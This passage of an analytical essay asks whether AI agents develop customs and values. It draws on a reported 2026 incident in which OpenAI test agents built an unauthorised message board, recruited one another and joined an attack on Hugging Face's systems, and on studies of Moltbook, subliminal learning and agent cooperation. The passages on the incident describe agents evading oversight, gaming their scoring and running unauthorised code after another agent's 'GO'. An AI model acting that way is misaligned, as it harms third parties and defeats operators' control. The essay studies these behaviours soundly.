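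On a sparse network, a post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun spread from about 1.6% of agents to 73%. A prediction that averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts missed this large cascade. It used a sharing probability of 45% for agents when one in three of their contacts had shared the post, but the measured probability was 82%.

The predictions succeeded by calculating the effects of interaction between agents. A supporter of the mirror objection might still take them as proof that everything was already in the model, and in a sense it was. But an agent with no sharing contacts never saw the post and so could not share it, and without influence between agents, the gun post would have stayed at 1.6%. The more useful lesson for the objection is that measuring a prior by testing a single agent without realistic social information can give a badly misleading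 picture of what a group of such agents will do. First choices in the naming game were misleading in the same way.

The predictions also succeeded partly because of the experiment's design. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so a complete table of their responses to those numbers describes them fully, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. They tested one model, one prompt and four posts. Sharing a post is also not a convention, since the agents were not trying to coordinate. Agents with long memories and individual instructions have far too many possible histories to measure. We can't yet predict what a group of such agents will settle on, even if their training and their messages to one another fully determine it.

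## The message board made by OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began messaging one another without permission and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Their messages are an unusually full record of customs forming among agents that had work to do. Nobody told these agents to set up a shared message board or how to behave on it, whereas owners could tell an agent what to post on Moltbook, and the experimenters in the naming game rewarded agents for matching.

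Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI gave each agent its own test task and intended it to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible, so the agents stuck on them had a good reason to look for help.

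Three people could not read that much text in six days at OpenAI, so they had AI agents do most of the sifting. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes and would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents they were studying look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. This problem is less likely to affect their message counts than their claims about motives, because the counts come from searching the text for fixed patterns. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' written reasoning they could quote, so they paraphrased some of it.

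### A custom that failed and then spread

By the evening of July 9, the board had become one enormous list, and agents had trouble finding messages meant for them. One agent made itself a mailbox, a labelled place where others could leave it messages, and announced it on the board, but no other agent ever used it.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had trouble with the same clutter. As Wijk and colleagues paraphrase its reasoning, it noted that mailboxes were "not the existing convention" and considered introducing one. It made a mailbox and posted instructions for using it. A few minutes later, it tried to leave a message in the mailbox of 23619B, an agent apparently working on the same task, but 23619B had none, so 23619E went back to posting on the main list. After about five more hours, 23619B left a message in 23619E's mailbox and later made its own.

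The earliest clear case of copying the investigators found came about three hours later. A mailbox labelled H3BLOSC had been on the board for seven minutes when another agent inspected it, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and made its own mailbox with the same form of label. That mailbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of July 13, 19,504 messages on the board had used mailboxes.

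Wijk and colleagues believe that 23619E did not get the idea from the first mailbox. If so, two agents invented mailboxes within hours of each other. This is unsurprising, because a mailbox is an obvious remedy for clutter to anyone who has read about email, and copies of one model are likely to think of the same remedy. Some of the other early mailboxes may also have been independent inventions that reflected a shared prior. The agent that copied H3BLOSC's mailbox, however, adopted a practice it had seen another agent use, which fits the definition of culture as something members of a group learn from one another.

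It was hardly a new culture, though. Mailboxes on the board served their usual function, so they don't meet the condition that an inherited element take on a new one. It also isn't obvious why the first mailbox stayed empty, since its owner had announced it clearly and asked a particular agent to leave a result there.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents also developed words for sharing work. They called the agent in charge of something its "owner", and wrote HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner, B, was unresponsive. A teammate, D, had a spare copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. D reasoned from the precedent of another agent, C, which had once waited for a time in a similar situation before stepping in. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored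 the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

An agent that judges what is reasonable by what another agent did before is following something very like a custom. What agents wrote on the board could also stop an action. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing a stranger, another vetoed the idea, and the first dropped it. But some agents ignored holds, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

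On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, an agent started adding cryptographic signatures, codes that readers can check to confirm who wrote a message. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed for checking, and agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, treating it as a mark of authority.

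Wijk and colleagues report that agents arriving after July 13 found the old board and adopted the first group's practice of signing, though the researchers did not investigate this later period. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel infers from OpenAI's report that the later agents ran on a newer and more capable model. If he is right, the practice passed between agents with different training. But software developers commonly use signatures, so the later agents already knew how to use them and may have taken from the board only the idea of using them there.

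### A mistaken belief and appeals to the group

The agents shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score their work. From the published paper on the test, they concluded that a grader would check how each agent had found its answer and fail any agent that had come across it improperly. They called such an agent "poisoned", and some tried to protect newcomers from becoming poisoned too. Hundreds of agents spent days on this problem, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

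Interaction may have had little to do with how this belief began, since several agents could have read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion. But it did help spread the belief. When the agent that founded the main board was running out of time, it left its notes to a successor with the same task and told it that the scorer was strict about how an agent got its answer. The successor then gave other agents hundreds of assignments, many of them aimed at the imaginary check.

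The belief also made agents easier to recruit for risky work. Some experiments could produce information that would help the whole group but were likely to ruin the volunteer's own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or were already "poisoned". One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Its recruiter told it that it would lose nothing, while the result "saves hundreds". The agent reasoned that its "gut" was against going ahead but that "continuity and fairness says go", and apparently decided to go ahead.

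These appeals are weaker evidence of loyalty than they first seem. One volunteer reasoned that it had almost nothing to lose: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that had proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own experiment when it judged the risk to its task too high. But agents often shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and the investigators did not notice any agents leaving the common work to others.

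An AI analyst also classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted to learn about the scoring and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. The large difference still suggests that agents joined mainly to pass their own tests.

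### Familiar stories about AI

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the most dramatic quotations in the record to fiction. They come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and he points to research showing that such reasoning can be a plausible invention unrelated to how the model reached its answer. He also argues that telling a model it is an AI makes it write more like the AIs in stories, and cites work on filtering such stories out of pretraining text. He thinks the model was probably justifying its outputs after the fact with "well-worn tropes".

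This explains the tone of the record very well. When one agent found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", much as a film character might on discovering other survivors. "Swarm" and "collective" are common names for groups of machines in science fiction. One agent called the risk a volunteer was taking "permadeath", a term from video games. The language of sacrifice may have come from the same sources.

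The objection that agents copy stories about rogue AI explains the mailboxes less well, because those stories rarely deal with overfull inboxes. A broader version can account for mailboxes, holds and signatures as ideas, since pretraining text also contains a lot about offices and software teams. Neither version explains why one mailbox stayed empty while another was imitated. Doubts about the agents' written reasoning also don't change what they did. The agent that dropped its plan to email a stranger had received a veto, whatever it wrote in its reasoning.

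Newport has since corrected part of his account. He first described a swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one main program splits up its task and starts other programs to do the parts. On September 1, he added that the METR report implied that OpenAI had instead run many hundreds of independent agents, which delegated little or no work in this way. He also noted that, according to other commentators, OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation, which might have made the communication "somewhat expected".

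If Newport's first account had been right, the agents would have been designed to cooperate, and there would be little to explain. In the corrected account, agents with separate tasks found one another. Newport called this the most unexpected part of the incident, and post-training explains it better than stories about AI do.

### What post-training rewarded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the messaging to training in which agents could delegate work to one another through an approved tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate. One would leave a note, often as a reminder to itself, and others would notice it and realise they were not alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unapproved communication stayed roughly constant, but the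 more serious kinds became much more common. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained the main model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration".

Persistence helps to explain which agents used the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

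(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join.

The best evidence for a trained disposition is that agents began exchanging messages again after their old ones were erased. They had been leaving one another messages during training since May. In early July, OpenAI erased these messages when, for unrelated reasons, it rebuilt the system the agents were using. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following evening. They could not have picked up the habit from the old board, because it no longer existed.

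The July agents may still have picked up the habit of looking for messages from earlier agents. OpenAI says that the main model was in training while the first messages were circulating. If agents that used those messages earned more reward, training would have made the model more likely to look for such messages. Earlier interaction would then have shaped the prior that the July agents started with. The effects of post-training and interaction are therefore harder to separate here than in experiments where the model stays fixed.

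A shared disposition would also explain why a similar board appeared elsewhere. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts by what was probably a separate group of OpenAI agents. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised boards, so the tendency doesn't depend on one company's training.

Post-training may also have made the appeals to the group more effective. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training agents to collaborate could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. OpenAI has not described training a version of the model without the collaboration tool to see whether it would behave differently. It based its explanation on a review of training records after the incident, and it describes the link to the tool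 as something it believes.

Rewarding collaboration would not by itself determine which customs the agents adopted, because it gives an agent a reason to look for others but not to prefer one form of mailbox to another. Training may partly explain the mistaken belief about scoring. OpenAI's models often reason about how a grader will judge them, and training may well encourage that habit. But the particular mistake came from a paper that agents read during the test.

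### What the agents settled among themselves

In July, other agents had started a board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder did not know about it. Within three hours of the founder's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board, and it soon became far more popular than the earlier one. A disposition to make boards explains why there were two, but not why agents came to prefer the later one. Once it had more readers, agents looking for help had a reason to choose it, which would have made it more popular still.

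Agents on the main board began their messages with "zz", which kept them at the top of the list. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the founder may have got the idea from an unrelated entry that happened to begin that way. If they are right, more than a thousand agents adopted a practice that began when one agent noticed a coincidence. This looks like path dependence, although one board is not enough evidence to tell how often agents would have settled on a different mark.

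The founder's first message was so short that it should have been hard to understand without more context. Other agents seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or a similar model working on similar tasks. Their shared prior made it easier for them to learn from one another. Evidence that the agents thought alike is therefore not evidence against their having influenced one another, since their similarity may partly explain why customs spread within hours.

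OpenAI also describes a case in which one message appears to have changed an agent's mind. The agent had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on another company's system. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board's posts about the attack, reasoned that it was unethical and declined to join, so what an agent read did not determine what it did. We also can't tell whether the first agent would have gone ahead without the message.

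Of the 533 agents on the board when the attack got under way, more than 90% soon took part. They may have followed one another, but they also had much the same training, faced similar tasks and learned of the same opportunity, which could also explain why so many joined. The copied mailbox is better evidence of influence because agents had easy alternatives, including the main list that all the others were using.

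Interaction on the July board can't explain why separate groups of agents also made boards, or why one agent reinvented a mailbox that another had already tried. Those facts suggest that the agents had something in common before they interacted.

### Whether it was a civilization

Patel described the events as the rise and fall of three "civilizations": the agents that exchanged messages in training, those on the July board, and those that arrived later. He compared the founder of the main July board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. When critics accused him of treating programs as people, he replied that he would also use the word "civilization" for an alien species that behaved this way. He argued that more than a thousand agents had organised themselves and that many had knowingly sacrificed themselves for shared goals. He thinks the word matters less than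 whether future models could manipulate the training of their successors.

The second of Patel's three civilizations could not read the first one's messages because OpenAI had erased them, so anything it inherited must have come through training. The third found the second's board and could read it. Only the link between the second and third resembles the way a human society leaves records for its descendants. Patel also points out that the agents called themselves a "collective", but this adds little to his case, since they had learned the word from human writing and would probably have used it whether or not they had a culture.

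Morris claims that the agents, like human tribes, moved from shared norms to sacrifice and then to institutions for preserving knowledge. The dates don't fit that sequence well either. On the board, the founder passed its notes to a successor on the morning of July 9, around the time of the first risky experiments, and both came before the first known mailbox.

According to the writer Venkatesh Rao, the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that nothing in the evidence justified Patel's descriptions of the agents as frustrated or excited, or as experiencing time. Patel had suggested, for instance, that a few hours on an impossible task probably felt like a week to them. Seth's objection is strong against claims like that one. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* presented the dispute as one about AI consciousness. But an agent can copy a mailbox without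 feeling anything, so the evidence about customs doesn't depend on whether Seth is right.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke also makes a practical case for human terms in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. He argues that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour better, and he expects human-like behaviour partly because models learn from human text. A supporter of the mirror objection could agree. If agents reproduce human patterns, human words will describe them well even if they have formed no culture of their own.

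Rao, who wrote his essay with AI assistance, thinks that many people on both sides have accepted familiar stories that go beyond the evidence. He calls this the "Mitty effect", after James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, whose ordinary errands set off heroic daydreams. A real detail suggests a story, and readers treat the rest as if someone had observed it. For example, one agent left notes to another, but the comparison with Philip and Alexander adds dynastic ambition that nobody observed. Rao sees the same effect in the agents, which built an elaborate picture of a grader from a passage in a paper. He adds that the AI analysts could present an agent's story to human readers as a finding in their summaries.

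He also criticises sceptics who describe the incident as just an ordinary security failure. Weak security explains how the agents could reach one another, but not why they divided up work or developed conventions once they had. To separate these issues, Rao distinguishes three kinds of autonomy:

- **Goals:** The agents would have had this if they had spontaneously adopted an ultimate aim of their own. Rao finds no demonstration that they did.
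- **Planning:** The agents clearly worked out for themselves how to pursue their aims.
- **Organisation:** To a significant degree, they arranged their own division of labour and rules.

Rao's distinction explains how the board can be good evidence of customs and poor evidence of values. The agents organised themselves, but most of what they did was an attempt to pass OpenAI's test. Although nobody directed them to divide up their work on the board, OpenAI had trained its models to delegate tasks and exchange information. The records of a single incident can't settle whether the agents' own narration affected what they did, but Rao proposes a way to test this.

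## Whether values diverge, and whether their origin matters

The customs on OpenAI's message board mostly served the agents' existing aim of passing their tests. A new value would change what agents aim for or what they are willing to give up to get it.

### Three marks of a value

In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, Scott Alexander imagines that one of the religions on Moltbook forbids tool calls on the Sabbath. An agent could post about this rule every day without changing its other behavior. Alexander asks whether it would also stop calling tools in its ordinary work, holding up a project one day a week for a programmer who had let it post for fun.

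If an agent that refused to make tool calls on Saturdays on a forum also refused when working on a programmer's code, its rule would have two marks of a value. The agent would follow it in different settings, and would do so even when that left work unfinished. But an agent whose owner had written "no tool calls on Saturdays" in its persona file would do the same just by following instructions. To count as a value, the rule must therefore also persist after the prompt that introduced it is removed.

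This last requirement needs care because what an agent picks up from other agents usually exists only as text, such as its notes. If an experimenter deleted all that text, only dispositions from training would remain, and no value formed through contact could pass the test. It seems fairer to remove what people wrote and leave the agent's own notes in place. An agent that obeyed every note it found would pass this easier version, so we would also want to check whether it drops other notes that get in the way of its work.

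Costs can also be smaller than they look, as with the volunteers on OpenAI's board who had little left to lose.

### How stable models' preferences are

Researchers have tested whether individual models' preferences hold across settings. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) had 30 models choose between short-term and long-term options. It argues that a model whose answer flips when the options change places is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference. When the scenario changed, some models' preference for the long-term option moved by more than 20 percentage points, while others' barely moved. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models' choices about economic trade-offs depended on how the options were presented.

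*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) came closer to testing choices that have consequences for the model, because its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues say that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, but human writing is full of complaints about tedious work, so imitation of the training data could still explain why models chose less of it.

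Talking to one another seems to change agents' assigned values only slightly. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people positions on a scale of values and let them converse. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, only 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted between their first two conversations and their complete record. This comparison understates drift, since the complete record includes those first two conversations. But with every model, the values of the simulated society as a whole differed from the ones the researchers had intended, leaning towards "survival" values, which put security first. Much of this distortion may have come from how the models played their characters from the start.

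### Friendliness on Moltbook

Moltbook's hostile manifestos attracted a lot of attention, but when Zhang and colleagues sorted posts by keyword, they counted 13,644 in favour of humans and only 646 against them, or 21 to 1. About 90% of posts fell into neither group, and the anti-human posts were often satirical.

Other studies describe a similarly mild tone. *The Moltbook Files* classed 66.6% of posts as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative, with little difference between communities, whereas on human platforms the topic usually predicts the emotional tone. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined a much larger set of almost 2.9 million posts. It found that negative posts drew more replies than others, but that most of those replies were neutral, and it found little evidence of negativity spreading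 from one day to the next. Feng and colleagues also report that agents in a conflict tended to disengage rather than escalate.

*The Moltbook Files* attributes the even tone to post-training, which rewards agreeable text, and suggests that the social environment was too thin to override it. This is plausible, because we wouldn't expect the tone from pretraining text alone when people rarely write this way on forums. The tone did change early on, when Zhang and colleagues' measure of average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours, though newcomers could account for the fall.

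None of this shows that agents value people. Writing a friendly post requires no sacrifice, and an agent could write one and still ignore its owner's interests at work.

### Cooperation among models from four Chinese laboratories

If values diverge, differences in training may explain it better than contact does. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared how models from four Chinese laboratories played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players decide whether to cooperate. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets five.

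The models wrote strategies in ordinary prose, 25 for each of three assigned attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. A single outside model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turned all of them into code, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, four with each attitude. More successful attitudes spread until one had taken over. The table shows what percentage of 500 runs ended with only aggressive agents, for three ways of asking the models for strategies.

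| Model | Direct request | Game disguised as a real-world situation | Strategy revised by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% |

With the direct request, four of the six pairwise differences between models were statistically significant. The Chinese models averaged 5.0%, the same average as four Western models in earlier work. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's cooperative disposition depends on the laboratory that made it, not the country.

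Contact between the models can't explain these differences, because each model wrote its strategies alone before the simulation began. Training is the most likely source, as in the donor game, where groups built from different companies' models also diverged.

But the differences are weak evidence about values, because the prompts assigned the attitudes. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, and they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Its 1% therefore reflects the failure of those aggressive strategies and doesn't show that the model is gentler. The ranking also depends on the wording more than we should expect if it reflected values. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the most aggressive outcomes with the direct request and the fewest when the prompt disguised the game, for example as a trade negotiation. Qwen3-Max's figure moved by 13 points between those two prompts,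 more than the eight points that separated the laboratories under the direct request.

### Training a model on agents' posts

Agents' habits would no longer depend on prompts if developers trained later models on what agents had written. *The Moltbook Files* tested the effects of such training by training copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and other copies on the same number of Reddit samples. The models then took TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. Another language model scored their answers to a separate set of questions for alignment, out of 100.

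| Training text | Intensity of training | Correct on TruthfulQA | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 36.6% | 93.1 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3% | 75.0 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4% | 86.9 |

Training on human posts from Reddit made the model less truthful by about as much as training on agents' posts from Moltbook, so the decline doesn't appear specific to agents' writing. The paper also describes a consistent decline in alignment, but the scores don't fall steadily, and the most intensive Moltbook training left the model with almost the same alignment score as before. The two lowest scores also have margins of error of about 15 and 17 points.

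This is useful evidence against the fear that agents' posts are unusually corrupting, although it comes from one model and one judge. It is weaker evidence on whether agents have values to pass on, because the researchers measured truthfulness and general alignment and did not check whether the model had picked up anything distinctive from Moltbook, such as a reluctance to delete old memories.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

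A model can also pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of the experiments as follows:

1. A prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
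2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any answer that isn't a properly formatted list.
3. The researchers train a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. The student never sees the teacher's prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a student whose teacher had no such prompt.

Students trained on a teacher's lists often came to favour the teacher's animal. A classifier could barely tell the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. In a test with politicians, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, while the comparison student named him in 0.06%. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on lists from teachers that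 favoured those animals.

It helps that teacher and student start as the same network. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For any input, its outputs change by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If a student with the original weights takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

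d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. So even lists of numbers tend to pull the student in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, and at worst they have no effect. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the result would not follow. The argument also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait by training, so it doesn't directly cover teachers that only had a prompt.

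In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, then used them as teachers to pass the preference down ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers from the generation before. Asked to choose an animal, the first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Two of the three teachers were chosen because the filter kept most of their number lists, so other chains might pass on the preference less well.

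The preference seemed to disappear when Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, which says only that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. Without that prompt, the tenth generation didn't mention owls once in 180 answers, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. When the researchers added the students' shift to the original model's activity, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the default prompt. A researcher who looked only at behaviour could therefore conclude that a preference had gone when the model still carried a trace of it.

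Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the whole effect fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. In their experiments, subliminal learning vanished when they trained all the weights, and mostly vanished when they changed the prompt. In their best result with Qwen's default prompt, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. Without that prompt, it did so in only 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so we can't tell whether LoRA was responsible there too.

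The student may not end up with the same trait as its teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher's preference for one colour could affect the student's preference for others.

The mirror objection covers only the influence of human writing and prompts, so it leaves out this kind of transmission. These students acquired a preference from another model through lists of numbers, and the prompts they answered didn't tell them what to prefer. A defender can correctly point out that the researchers chose the owl and that the student knew about owls from human text, but neither fact explains why the student came to prefer owls to other animals.

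Subliminal learning is not yet culture, though. In these experiments, people gave the first model its preference and trained each successor on the previous model's output. The models were separate copies with no group to sustain the preference, which faded over the generations. The process would be much closer to culture if agents developed a preference together and new models trained on their output kept it and passed it on.

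*The Moltbook Files* could easily have missed such a preference. Its Qwen model was probably unrelated to most of the models that wrote the posts, and Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between unrelated models. Vo and colleagues cite one study in which ordinary language passed a trait between different models, so posts may transmit traits better than numbers do.

### When role-play is enough to do harm

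For many purposes, it may not matter where an agent's values came from or whether they are really its own. Alexander proposes asking instead whether what agents write has real causes and effects. Suppose an agent posts that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site. If bugs in the project made the complaint more likely, and the agent chooses a different kind of project the next day, then "annoyed" is a good description of it, whether or not it feels anything.

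Alexander also imagines someone at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, pillages the local bank and overthrows the mayor. It makes no difference to the mayor that this began as a performance. Similarly, an agent that deletes its owner's files because it is playing a rebellious machine has still deleted the files. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*, likewise argues that for many questions, though not all, what matters is that AIs act as if they had wants and goals.

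Experiments support the idea that values can change how groups of agents develop even when researchers assign those values. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), agents assigned the value of power sought control through aggression and alliances, while agents assigned benevolence shared resources and formed lasting exchanges.

Alex Imas and colleagues make the practical case in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. They ran 3,680 sessions in which an agent summarised a document as "Worker C" on a team. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times, and the manager never explained what was wrong. In a survey afterwards, the overworked agents expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. Unequal pay and a rude manager made little difference.

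In a smaller follow-up, the agents wrote notes for later copies of themselves. The notes seldom mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. Copies that read notes from overworked agents became more critical too, on average, even though their own work was easy. This is a form of learning between agents that needs no change to the model.

A reader replied that the agents had recognised a familiar story about badly treated workers and taken on a matching persona. Imas and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that the explanation hardly matters to someone whose insurance claim goes to such an agent. This is a convincing reason for concern, but they measured only what agents said in surveys, tweets and opinion pieces. They suggest that disaffected agents might shirk or sabotage their work, but leave testing this to a later study. They also saw signs that the agents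 knew they were in an experiment.

Much of Moltbook also falls short of Alexander's standard. One agent thanked another for a workflow and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, which no agent there could have done. Others planned a strike for March 1, but the organiser had only two recruits when Alexander wrote. Alexander said even a small strike would be the kind of real effect that matters. Zhang and colleagues classed some posts as attacks, such as appeals to break free of human control, and found that 4.9% of the replies to them were compliant. That is a reason to worry about role-played rebellion, although an agent that agrees in a comment may not act on it elsewhere.

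### Why the origin decides the remedy

Someone who cares only about effects still has to know how to prevent harmful ones, and that depends on their cause. Anthropic makes this point about harmful behaviour in general, saying that a model that fails to recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and acts anyway.

The right response to a hostile post could depend on where the hostility came from. If the agent's owner dictated the post, the site can suspend the account, and retraining the model would achieve nothing. *The Moltbook Illusion* attributes most of the famous hostile posts to people, though its evidence from posting times is weak. If the hostility came from stories about AI in the pretraining text, developers can change that text, as Tice and colleagues did with good results. If post-training rewarded it, they need to change the rewards. If agents picked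 it up from one another, their owners can restrict contact or clear the agents' notes. Where agents' own dispositions and their contact both contribute, *ValueFlow* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. It deliberately alters values in a network of agents, then separates the resulting drift into the part caused by how agents respond and the part caused by who reads whom.

A remedy aimed at the wrong source can fail completely. For example, erasing the old messages didn't stop OpenAI's agents from messaging one another, probably because training had disposed them to do so. In subliminal learning, removing every mention of owls from the training data doesn't stop the student model from acquiring a preference for them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success from keeping the student close to the original model early in training. A filter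 that searched overworked agents' notes for political opinions would find very little, because the notes mostly described the work.

In an emergency, an owner can revoke an agent's passwords without knowing why it is deleting files. But knowing the origin of a behavior helps predict what agents will do next. If an agent stops calling tools on the Sabbath, its owner can order it to continue that day. Whether it stops again the following week, and whether the owner's other agents do the same, depends on whether the rule is in its persona file, in notes it took from another agent, or in the model they all share.

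## Tests that could separate the explanations

Observing a pattern in a group is not enough to identify its cause. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes this point about simulated societies in general, and instead tests a suspected cause by changing it and measuring the effect. The table applies this approach to an apparent custom, such as agents refusing to delete old notes. Each column shows what we should expect if one source were mainly responsible for the custom.

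| Test | Pretraining text | People's prompts | Post-training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same agents apart | Custom still appears | Still appears | Still appears | Becomes rarer or disappears |
| Have one model write every part | Still appears | Still appears if the model gets all the prompts | Still appears | Still appears if later parts can build on earlier ones |
| Repeat the run many times | Same custom in most runs | Same custom until the prompts change | Same custom in most runs | Small groups often end up with different customs |
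| Compare models before and after post-training | Present before | Follows the prompt at both stages | Appears or changes afterwards | Contact makes a difference at both stages |
| Filter the training text or end it at a date | Weakens once the relevant text is gone | Persists if the prompts supply the idea | Persists if the rewards stay the same | Customs still form, perhaps with other content |
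| Use a game with no known precedent | Agents play as in the nearest familiar game | Agents follow the instructions | Agents follow trained habits, such as cooperating | Agents adjust to what their partners do |
| Replace every member | Returns even after all records are gone | Lasts as long as the prompts do | Returns even after all records are gone | Lasts only if newcomers can learn it from members or records |
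| Swap an agent's narration for neutral text | Behaviour changes if familiar wording was prompting a role | Little change | Little change | Other agents change if they were relying on the wording |

Explanations based on pretraining, prompts and post-training often make the same prediction, because all three shape an agent before it meets other agents. One test will therefore rarely settle which explanation is right.

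### Keeping agents apart

Isolating agents is the most direct way to test whether interaction matters, but the isolated agents must write as much as the connected ones. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, made groups of eight copies of a Qwen model and gave each copy a private brief on how to divide a budget. In some groups, the copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds. In others, each copy either wrote only to itself, with the same number of model calls, or did nothing. All the copies took a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, at the start and the end. The table shows the extra change in their scores, summed over five traits.

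| Comparison | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, compared with doing nothing | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Writing alone, compared with doing nothing | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Talking, compared with writing alone | 0.23 | 0.20 |

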